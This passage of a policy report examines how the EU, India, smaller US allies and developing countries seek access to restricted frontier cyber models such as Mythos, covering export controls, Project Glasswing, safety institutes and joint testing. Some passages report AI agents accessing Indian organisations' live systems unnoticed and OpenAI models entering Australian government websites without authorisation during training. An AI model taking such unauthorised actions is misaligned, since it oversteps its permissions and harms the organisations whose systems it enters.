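Once a model is on sale in Europe, the Commission can demand information from its provider. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and demanded more. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since.

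An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged the Commission to move beyond questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. Removal would also hurt the European companies and hospitals that use the model, so the Commission would hesitate to order it over a disagreement about access. A fine is easier to impose, and few developers would abandon a market of about 450 million people to avoid one.

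Before release, the size of the European market matters less. A developer loses few European sales by keeping a restricted model from Europe for a few months, as the long wait for Mythos showed. It can also launch an ordinary model in Europe later than elsewhere. The law gives a developer some reason to cooperate early if it plans to launch in Europe soon, since a problem found before launch is easier to fix than one that leads to an investigation. The AI Office would need testers who could find such problems in the time available.

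The Commission is also preparing a "Blueprint", due by the end of 2026, on how European organisations should get access to restricted cyber models. It will include plans in case a developer or a foreign government cuts off access, but will impose no new obligations on developers.

The AI Act also cannot override American export law. If the Commission demanded a model's weights, a developer that could not get a licence to send them would probably pay a European fine rather than risk criminal penalties in the United States.

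## India: what a large market has and has not won

India has a great many customers, though it lacks the EU's power to fine developers and AISI's record of testing unreleased models. The argument is that if American companies want Indian users and contracts, they should be willing to give the Indian government early access to their models in return.

India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic (2026) announced this on 16 February, when it opened an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo. Anthropic's run-rate revenue in India (recent sales projected over a full year) had doubled since October 2025. Air India was using Claude to write software, and Cognizant, an American technology services company with a large Indian workforce, was supplying it to 350,000 employees worldwide. OpenAI began letting customers in India store their data in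 the country in May 2025, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*.

It is unclear how much money this represents. Anthropic has not said whether it ranks markets by users, conversations or sales, and it does not publish India's share of its revenue. The ranking covers only the chat service and excludes what businesses pay to build Claude into their own software. Doubled sales could mean a rise from $20 million to $40 million or from $200 million to $400 million, and a company would try much harder to keep the larger amount.

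### Turning customers into leverage

A government could threaten to shut a developer out of its market. Carrying out that threat would hurt India, where nearly half of Claude's use is for computing and mathematical tasks, such as building applications and modernising old systems. Indian software companies would lose a tool that their foreign competitors kept. Indian officials do not seem to have made this threat in 2026.

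A government could also promise contracts, but most of the deals Anthropic announced in February were with private companies and charities. These customers already had the products they wanted and had no reason to give them up to get a ministry earlier access to the next model. Indian officials said the government would not represent private companies seeking access to Mythos and would focus on national concerns and critical infrastructure, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which relays an Economic Times report. This avoided favouritism, but it meant the government was not bargaining for the customers who made India valuable to Anthropic.

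The third option is a rule that foreign models must run on servers in India, which the government did pursue.

These methods work only if the developer is free to agree. When the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, to avoid breaking the order, so it will not defy an American order to protect its Indian sales.

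A large market could still help India indirectly. A developer with a growing business in India has a reason to ask the US government for permission to supply Indian customers, and it may have better contacts in Washington than the Indian embassy does. But those customers would be only one consideration in talks between an American company and its own government, and officials who fear a leak may give them little weight.

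### April and May: talks, and a demand for local servers

India began asking for Mythos within weeks of its announcement on 7 April. The first members of Project Glasswing were mostly American companies, and none was Indian. *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the model a threat "as big as a threat of war" to the country's digital network. She told banks to secure their systems and asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a way for them to respond together.

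By the end of April, Indian officials were negotiating with the US government and, separately, with Anthropic at its headquarters. They wanted Indian companies to have access to Mythos but did not want to favour some over others, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. These aims were hard to reconcile because Anthropic was choosing a small number of organisations, so any agreement would leave most Indian companies out. Nasscom, which represents the Indian software industry, also wrote to Anthropic. It argued that software systems around the world depend on Indian companies, so protecting those companies would protect their customers as well.

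In May the government added the demand for local servers. Outlook Business, citing Moneycontrol, reported that officials argued AI used in banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure could not run on foreign machines because of the legal, compliance and national security risks. OpenAI's storage arrangement did not meet this demand because the model still ran abroad. A bank might keep its records in India, but each question its staff asked about them would be sent abroad for processing.

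Running a model on a server in India requires putting its weights there. Local hosting is therefore much more demanding for a developer than local data storage, because the developer would have to protect another copy of its most valuable file in another country. The developer would also depend more on US permission, because US export law applies more clearly to weights than to a model's answers.

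Local hosting would not have protected India from the June cutoff either. The Commerce Department's letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so serving Indian users from a copy in Mumbai would also have needed a licence. Anthropic could also have switched that copy off, unless it had handed the weights to an Indian operator. That would have given India something close to white-box access, the kind developers are least willing to grant.

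Outlook Business linked the demand for local hosting to the danger that someone would use Mythos to attack UPI, the payment system on which hundreds of millions of Indians rely. But hosting a copy in India would not stop such an attack, because the attacker could use a model running anywhere. Local hosting better addresses the concern that Indian banks and agencies would have to send sensitive code abroad for a foreign model to check. At the time of the Moneycontrol report, Anthropic had given no assurance that it would host its models in India.

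### June: entry, cutoff and an assurance

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Glasswing, and Indian officials confirmed the next day that some of them were Indian. Fewer than ten were Indian, and Anthropic had asked the new members not to discuss the details for a few days. Myind lists the sectors involved as cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance. Sources told the news agency PTI that the Indian members included both government and private bodies, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026).

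India's large IT services companies were not on the list, although Nasscom had lobbied for their inclusion. Anthropic described many of the new partners as vendors whose code many other organisations rely on, and the Indian companies seem to fit that description. Anthropic required every member to meet strict security standards, but neither Anthropic nor the companies said whether security was the reason they were left out.

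The Indian organisations received Claude Mythos Preview, the version announced in April, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Its successor, Mythos 5, followed on 9 June, and three days later the US directive cut off all its foreign users.

India raised the cutoff with American officials later that month at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, led the Indian delegation. On 25 June he told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had mentioned that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

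The commitment Krishnan described, not to withdraw technology that India already has, does not oblige anyone to supply a new model and does not cover testing a model before release. He described it slightly differently to the news agency ANI, as an understanding that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners". The United States would presumably decide which countries count as trusted.

The American side was more guarded in public. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, spoke of "very sensitive national security discussions" and a "gradual, measured approach", according to Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026). Neither government published a text, so even if officials made a sincere promise, India would have had no document to point to if a later Commerce Secretary took a different view.

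The next day, "trusted" American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). This first group therefore did not include India's Glasswing members.

### Why India was still asking in July

In early June, officials said that Indian organisations had access to Mythos. But on 3 July Krishnan told a cybersecurity conference that India was still talking with its American counterparts "to get access for Project Glasswing", according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later he said the government was still negotiating a formal process for access and named US export restrictions as a hurdle, according to IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

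Distinguishing companies' access from the government's resolves most of the contradiction. In June, a handful of organisations received access. The government had specifically asked for CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, to be included, but officials said only that it could be among the public bodies through which the government would receive a preview. In July, Krishnan described how CERT-In was preparing for a model it did not yet have. A state-owned bank could have been using Mythos Preview while the ministry and its cybersecurity agency were still waiting for access.

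The two versions of Mythos explain some of the rest. The directive did not apply to Anthropic's other models, as Anthropic said at the time, so it should not have affected Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was harder to get back because Anthropic was still working out foreign members' access with the US government after the controls ended on 30 June. An Indian company could therefore have had Mythos Preview in July while still waiting for Mythos 5.

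PTI's sources said in June that government agencies were among the Indian participants, which does not quite fit the account above. The sources may have been counting state-owned companies as government. Or officials may have announced an agency's access before Anthropic had provided it, and the dispute in Washington then delayed it. The participants' names are not public, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

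Krishnan made his remark about export restrictions two weeks after the controls on both models had ended. He could have meant the American approval that foreign partners still needed, or the chance of another sudden order. Either would have been a barrier even without a formal ban, and India could not have removed it by improving its offer to Anthropic.

### CERT-In's substitutes

Without waiting for Mythos, CERT-In set up a sandbox, or "war room", where staff used other AI models to find and fix flaws in software. Krishnan called the work a "dry run" that would have the agency's procedures ready when Mythos arrived. The government was also planning a unified command against threats from the newer models, according to *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026).

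IANS reported that the substitute models offered an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, it had reported Krishnan as saying that existing models could carry out 60 to 70% of the cybersecurity testing, which is a different claim. If CERT-In's models could handle 65% of 1,000 checks, 350 would remain. But a model with 65% of Mythos's capabilities might complete nearly all the routine checks and none of the difficult ones.

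The earlier version is easier to believe because it estimates how much of a known job the agency could do. A percentage of capability means little without a named test, and hacking ability does not always rise smoothly. An average score across many tasks could make GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra look fairly close, even though only Astra could break into AISI's Zero Energy network.

Still, the substitutes were useful, since weaker models had matched Fable in finding the flaws at issue in June. Krishnan pointed out that many of the weaknesses Mythos finds had stayed open because people thought them unimportant or too expensive to fix. An agency with a cheaper model can close many of those. The flaws it misses are probably the harder ones, where an attacker with a stronger model has the advantage.

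An incident in October showed how much India still depended on foreign developers for information. CERT-In issued an alert after AI agents had accessed Indian organisations' live systems. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), none of the organisations had noticed, and each learned of the access from the model's provider, which had discovered it in an internal review.

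### November: Mythos arrives as officials turn to Indian models

On 3 November, 30 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, IT ministry sources told PTI that CERT-In had gained access to it, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). They said that the agency would begin by experimenting, that "it will be a slow process", and that "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

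This caution makes sense because CERT-In risks revealing India's weaknesses to an outside company, the same risk that worried EU officials before ENISA received the model.

The sources did not say which version CERT-In had. It cannot have been the public release of Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic did not launch that until 9 November. It is not publicly known whether CERT-In has since moved to Mythos 5.2.

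That same day, however, officials said the government was likely to promote Indian models in state-run critical sectors such as defence and aerospace, and might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The Indian models would come from the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) that the government approved in March 2024. The mission has approved 20 models from 12 developers, including Sarvam and BharatGen.

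The two policies are compatible. CERT-In can use Mythos to search for flaws, and if Washington cuts off access, its other work can continue. A defence system built around a foreign model might stop working the same day. After June, a government had good reason to minimise that kind of dependence.

Domestic models are a weaker replacement for Mythos itself. An official said that some had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models but did not name a test, so this figure has the same problem as the estimate for CERT-In's substitutes. Several of the developers expect to release models over the next 12 to 15 months, but foreign models will probably have improved by then as well. Even an excellent Indian model would not show the government what the next American one could do to Indian networks.

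The plan protects India but gives it little bargaining power. It would close part of the market to foreign companies, but that part covers work for which India would be reluctant to use a foreign model anyway. Some defence bodies were already building "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose little by being excluded, because these customers were always unlikely to buy from them.

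On 15 November India signed the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica meeting, along with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including software and technical knowledge, as well as the ports, energy networks and communications that AI supply chains depend on. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

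The declaration mentions mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, but as Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out, it does not give India automatic access to controlled technology. Its firmer commitments are to prevent theft and illicit transfer. These could help India later, because a country that shows it can protect American technology has a better case for receiving it. For now, the developer and Washington still decide whether India gets access to each model.

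By December, several Indian organisations could use a restricted model, but there was no public sign that any Indian body had tested a frontier model before release.

| Indian body | Use of Mythos | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|
| A few unnamed organisations in banking, telecoms and other sectors | Mythos Preview, from June | None reported |
| CERT-In | Yes, reported on 3 November; version not stated | None reported |
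| Large IT services companies | Not in the June group | None reported |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | None reported | None reported |

### Who in India could test an unreleased model?

India has an AI safety institute, at least in name. The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission's work on "Safe & Trusted AI". It designed the institute as a hub linking universities and other partners rather than a single laboratory.

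This design suits research on many separate problems, such as bias or model performance in Indian languages, but it is awkward for testing an unreleased model. A developer would want to know who could log in, where they would keep the transcripts and who would answer for a breach. If researchers at six universities took part, the developer would have to check six sets of staff and computers. India could avoid this by giving the work to one secure team at the hub.

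The government does not yet seem to see the institute as that team. In its talks with Anthropic, it asked for access for CERT-In, which defends networks. This was a sensible choice for finding flaws in Indian software, but CERT-In would not normally study whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon or misbehaves without being told to, both of which AISI tests for.

*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article published in Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026, argues that India still lacks a proper institute to test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. If India waits, the article warns, other countries will decide what AI safety means for the developing world and India will "inherit their answers". The argument concerns protection as well as influence, because a model could pass every British test in English and still help a fraudster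 in Tamil, and a British institute has little reason to look for that.

Others had made related proposals in the preceding weeks, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, called for independent checks of AI systems and tiered rules on who may use them. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) described frontier AI as both an operational and a geopolitical risk, and called for India to get better at evaluating it.

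The government has reasons for not making this a priority. Analysts told CNA (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026) that India was not pushing the frontier of AI, so spreading the technology and managing its effects were more immediate concerns. That is a reasonable argument against spending heavily on research into slowing AI down, but a less convincing one against testing, because a country that adopts foreign models quickly has more to lose from a flaw in them than one that adopts them slowly.

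India would probably find it harder to recruit people who can build difficult tests, and to earn developers' trust, than to find the money. At 125 rupees to the pound, AISI's £80 million a year is 10 billion rupees, about a tenth of the IndiaAI Mission's total budget. CERT-In's sandbox gives India a start on the practical side, since staff there have already practised running models on sensitive code in a controlled setting.

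### What market size explains

Britain's AISI had access to Mythos when it launched in April, but India's CERT-In had to wait until November. India is the larger market by Anthropic's own ranking, which places it second in Claude.ai use, almost certainly behind the United States. The comparison is imperfect, because AISI wanted to test the model and CERT-In wanted to use it, but it suggests that skill and an existing relationship counted for more than market size.

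Anthropic's choices within India are also hard to explain by commercial importance. The large IT services companies would be among the most attractive customers in the country, but the group that joined in June did not include them.

Cyber defence explains the selection better. Anthropic said that it chose organisations where a successful attack could do far-reaching damage, in some cases affecting more than 100 million people. Few countries have as many such organisations as India, which has vast payment and telecoms networks. India's size probably did help, then, but because of how many people an attack could harm, not how much they spend on Claude.

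The effect of strategic alignment is harder to measure. India joined Pax Silica in February, but membership did not get an Indian company into the first Glasswing group in April or protect India from the cutoff in June. Membership did get Krishnan a meeting with senior American officials within two weeks of the cutoff. A country that Washington distrusted would probably not have had such a meeting, or received Mythos for its cybersecurity agency. Alignment therefore seems necessary for access but not sufficient. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration too, less than two months after the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

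The timing of India's access fits American decisions better than changes in the Indian market. India had roughly the same customers in July as in June, but by July Anthropic needed to settle foreign access to Mythos 5 with the US government. The market may still have helped out of public view. Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru and was talking to the ministry, and it may have argued for India's access in Washington, though neither side has said so.

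The market argument has not been fully tested on pre-release access, because India's reported negotiations were about using Mythos and hosting Claude. India was not part of the 2023 testing agreement at Bletchley, and there is no public sign that it has since asked a developer to let an Indian institute examine a model before launch. Such a request might cost the developer less than local hosting, since a small team could test the model remotely on the company's servers, though India would first have to choose that team.

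## Smaller allies and developing countries: restricted releases and joint tests

The Indian organisations that received Mythos Preview in June 2026 were part of an expansion of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had started the project in April with roughly 50 mostly American partners, and on 2 June it announced that it would add about 150 organisations. Several smaller American allies also got the model through this expansion. It was still a restricted release, so it did not give any government pre-release access.

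### Who joined Glasswing

Reports differ slightly on how many countries the expansion reached. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) says 15, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says more than 15. TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*, relaying a Financial Times report, names 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

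TechCrunch describes these countries as friendly to the United States. That is looser than requiring an alliance, since Switzerland is neutral and India has no defence treaty with Washington. But none of the countries named is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

Anthropic's expansion added industries that had few members in the April group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, but the company declined to name the new members. The Financial Times listed several organisations with access, including the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, as well as NATO and ENISA. The Japanese government and some Japanese banks also joined, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, welcomed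 its access. Until then, Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies without letting them use the model, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

Anthropic required members to have adequate security and selected them for the harm that an attack on their code could do. The second criterion works against small countries, because Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New Zealand has only about five million people, so even a water company serving the whole country would fall far short of that number. Any member there either supplies software to other countries or is an exception.

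Even with the newcomers, Glasswing had only about 200 members. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

The US government influenced the expansion, but it is unclear how much. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the White House opposed adding about 70 companies in the spring, partly over computing power, and Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was talking with the government about adding more parties. About a month later, Anthropic added twice that many organisations. It credits "close collaboration" with the US government, among others, but does not say whether officials approved the list. Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the wider access "for like-minded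 nations", which suggests he saw it as both a political and a technical choice.

Under the export controls imposed ten days later, the new members could keep Mythos Preview but had to wait for its successor. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the American approach as "volatile" but predicted that many allies would applaud the decision to lift the controls.

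Some governments reduced their dependence on Anthropic by approaching its main rival, OpenAI. In May South Korea became the third country to join GTAC, OpenAI's programme for cooperation on AI security. Its government was still seeking access to Glasswing at the time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. OpenAI also signalled that it would supply Japan with a model to rival Mythos. A second supplier helps if one company is selective about who gets access, but not if Washington restricts both companies.

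### What the allied institutes have signed

A government that wants to test models before release needs a different kind of agreement, such as the American memoranda of August 2024. These set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release, according to the official announcement, which Quality Digest reprinted.

Japan's published terms offer much less. Its AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 and another with OpenAI in May 2026. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods. Its *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes a similar exchange that also covers cybersecurity and safety in particular industries. Neither summary mentions giving the institute a model. The full memoranda could contain more, but the institute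 would probably have announced early access if it had secured it.

South Korea reached two agreements in June 2026. Its AI Safety Institute and OpenAI will share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, Digital Today reports. They will also exchange technical information for developing evaluation frameworks, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026).

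The Korean science ministry's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to testing. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* reports that the ministry will assess how people might misuse models in Korean. It also plans red-team evaluations of AI agents, in which testers try to make a system fail. The reported terms do not specify whether the models will be unreleased. Separately, Anthropic is giving up to 60 Korean academic researchers access to Claude for work that includes safety and evaluation, which could train some of the testers Korea would need later.

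Australia published the full text of its agreement with Anthropic. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute. It has no legal effect, does not commit either side to any future arrangement and does not promise access to models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called working with the institute "central" to the memorandum and promised to share findings.

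The memorandum could lead to a stronger agreement. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing for the signing by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, compares the memorandum to a "head agreement" under which departments might later negotiate details, for instance on AI safety. But the first aim the briefing lists for the meeting is to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia.

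In his speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, told an audience in Sydney that the institute was already testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month. He did not say whether those models were unreleased, so his remark is not evidence of pre-release access.

The clearest evidence about Canada and Singapore concerns their work with other governments. Canada's institute has a March 2026 cooperation agreement with Australia's, and Singapore's has led international tests. Neither fact shows what these institutes may have agreed with developers.

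| Country | Population | Security ties with the United States | Agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic | Pre-release access in the published terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 123 million | Defence treaty | Institute has one with each | None mentioned |
| South Korea | About 52 million | Defence treaty | Institute with OpenAI; ministry with Anthropic | None mentioned |
| Canada | About 41 million | NATO and Five Eyes | Not established | Not established |
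| Australia | About 28 million | Defence treaty and Five Eyes | Government with Anthropic | None |
| Singapore | About 6 million | Close defence partner without a mutual defence treaty | Not established | Not established |

### Security ties, staff and customers

Neither customers nor close intelligence ties appear to be enough to win a country early access. Japan has the customers, and Australia belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, but both countries' published terms provide only for cooperation.

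Population is only a rough guide to a country's commercial weight. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) estimates that the largest American cloud companies have disclosed plans to invest $18.1 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia. The amounts are close even though Japan has more than four times as many people. Merchant warns that this investment may not protect Australia, because developers may serve their larger markets first if computing power runs short.

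The biggest measurable difference from Britain is money for testing. Merchant puts the annual budgets of the Australian and Canadian institutes at 7.5 million and 11 million Australian dollars, against 132 million for AISI. Her AISI figure equals £66 million, less than the £80 million that Business Quarter reports, but it is still 12 times Canada's budget and nearly 18 times Australia's. Australia has recruited some people with the right experience, including former staff of AISI and Google DeepMind, but it cannot hire many of them on that budget.

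In 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute concentrated on writing guides for companies, working on international standards and releasing a free evaluation tool. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists "in-house capabilities for AI evaluation" among the institute's future aims. The guides may help thousands of Japanese businesses use AI safely, but they give a developer little reason to share an unreleased model.

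Merchant doubts that another general-purpose institute would add much, since ten governments now belong to the international network of such institutes and private testing firms are growing. She recommends that Australia specialise in national security evaluations that draw on its intelligence agencies' knowledge of adversaries. South Korea's plan to study misuse in Korean is another kind of specialisation that needs no secret intelligence. It would still be useful to developers, who can hire excellent hackers in California more easily than they can find people who know how Korean fraudsters talk to their victims.

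### What the network tests together

All five institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members are the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, France and Kenya, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). The network has published three joint testing exercises.

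The first joint test, in November 2024, was a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already published for anyone to download. The institutes wanted to see whether they would get comparable results from the same tests. Small choices, such as how to word a question or score an answer, can change a model's result.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers put translated questions to two open-weight models, whose weights the developers have published. They used ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were stronger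 in some than in others. Each institute could supply speakers who recognised an evasive or harmful answer in their own language, which made the work easy to divide.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. This time the testers used both open-weight and closed models, on tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in how to run such tests than in which model did best.

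The published accounts of the three exercises do not mention any unreleased models. The United States, which has the most agreements for early access, is not among the nine participants that the UK AI Security Institute lists for the third exercise. It has remained active in the network, and CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations. CAISI wants the network to promote sound measurement and said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026), but neither goal involves offering other members a model to examine.

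Still, Kenya could take part in two exercises without needing any American company's trust. The exercises also make one institute's results more useful to another, because a ministry in Kenya or Australia can better judge a British finding if its own staff have run the same kind of test.

### Why open-weight models are easier to share, and what they leave out

Public weights remove most of the confidentiality problem. A tester cannot leak a file that anyone can download, and no developer has to approve the test. Ten institutes can each change the model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the most dangerous kind of access, and then exchange full transcripts. If their results differ, they can rerun the same file to find out why. Some findings still need protection, since a list of working jailbreaks would help an attacker no matter who owns the model.

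The US review process may not cover open-weight models. Participants at an August meeting on the process discussed excluding them, according to Money Today (2026). If the US does exclude them, other institutes could fill the gap by testing these models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

However, a government may learn very little about the next closed model from testing an open-weight one. A government that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, would have badly misjudged GPT-6 Astra, even though both came from the same developer. The best open-weight models also trail the frontier, so a government that relies on them learns about a danger after someone else has built a model that poses it.

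An open-weight model also comes without the developer's separate filters, so testers cannot use one to check whether OpenAI's biological classifiers work or whether Anthropic's cyber safeguards still have a loophole.

### Countries with neither a large market nor an alliance

Most developing countries have less to offer than any of the five allies. The government of a country with few paying customers and no intelligence partnership with Washington cannot easily persuade a developer or the US government to make an exception for it. But these countries need protection at least as much, because their hospitals use many of the same operating systems and databases as American ones, and attackers can reach them from anywhere.

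Australia's experience shows that a country can be harmed by a model it had no chance to test. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models entered Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. It apologised in September and conceded that it should have responded better. The Australian government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

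Early access might not have prevented that breach, because the models were still inside OpenAI when it happened. But the case suggests that a model can endanger a country before people there can use it. Australia could demand an explanation from OpenAI and threaten it with a regulator. A country with few OpenAI customers could make only a much weaker threat, and might not discover a similar breach at all.

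Restricted releases could even increase the risk for countries outside them. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target anyone who has not updated. Anthropic reported in June that its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and fixing them. A bank with a large security team can install the fixes within days, but a district hospital that shares one technician with three other hospitals may take months and remain exposed to these attacks in the meantime.

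A government that waits for access through Glasswing also risks criminals getting a similar model first. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. The six-month mark was December 2026.

These reasons support giving poorer countries early help more strongly than they support giving each of them an unreleased model. Few people can do the testing, even in rich countries, and a test like Zero Energy takes months to build. A ministry with four engineers could ask a new model questions about dangerous topics and learn little that the developer had not already published. The engineers could do more good if AISI told them which kinds of system the model could break into, and they spent the month before release updating those systems. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*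 (Jili, 2026) also connects the questions that Mythos raises about access with the capacity of institutions.

Relying on other countries' test results makes sense for cyberattacks on common software, because a finding made in Britain applies almost unchanged in Zambia. It works less well for dangers tied to a local language, such as fraud in Tamil. Results also help only if they arrive in time, and a country that depends on them has to trust the United States or Britain not to classify the most important ones. So even a country that mainly wants results needs a few people who can question them and run a small test of their own.

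### Local models as a way round the queue

When access to American models is restricted, governments can run open-weight models on their own machines or fund domestic or regional ones. India is promoting domestic models for its critical sectors. France and Canada have backed Mistral and Cohere, and one proposal in Australia calls for spending up to 5 billion Australian dollars over five years on government-owned "AI factories". Other projects pool effort across a region. Singapore's SEA-LION models serve South-East Asian languages, and Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT for Latin America. Both projects have built on open-weight models from larger developers, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

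As in India, the appeal of a country holding its own model is that no foreign official can switch it off and sensitive data can stay in the country. For translating public services or answering farmers' questions, a model that works well in the local language may be better than a stronger one that does not.

Merchant argues that such models cannot replace access to frontier models. If American models are restricted, a weaker local one will not match what attackers have, and if they are not, buying them is cheaper than building a rival. She adds that Mistral and Cohere are falling further behind despite heavy investment, and that a country using open-weight models depends on developers continuing to give capable systems away.

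Merchant's argument is strong for finding hidden flaws, because a second-best model may miss the flaw that matters. It is less convincing for everyday work, where a country may reasonably pay more for a model it cannot suddenly lose. Her comparison also leaves out that running and retraining local models gives engineers practice in handling weights, securing servers and measuring what a model can do. An institute would need people with those skills before any developer trusted it with an unreleased model.

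## Security clearances and secrecy agreements as a way in

Even an institute with skilled engineers has to convince a developer, and often the US government, that it can keep a secret. Governments face the same problem when they share weapons designs or intelligence, and they have standard ways to handle it, such as security clearances and secrecy agreements. A country that cannot get unreleased models could try using these methods to gain access.

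### Vetting people, buildings and governments

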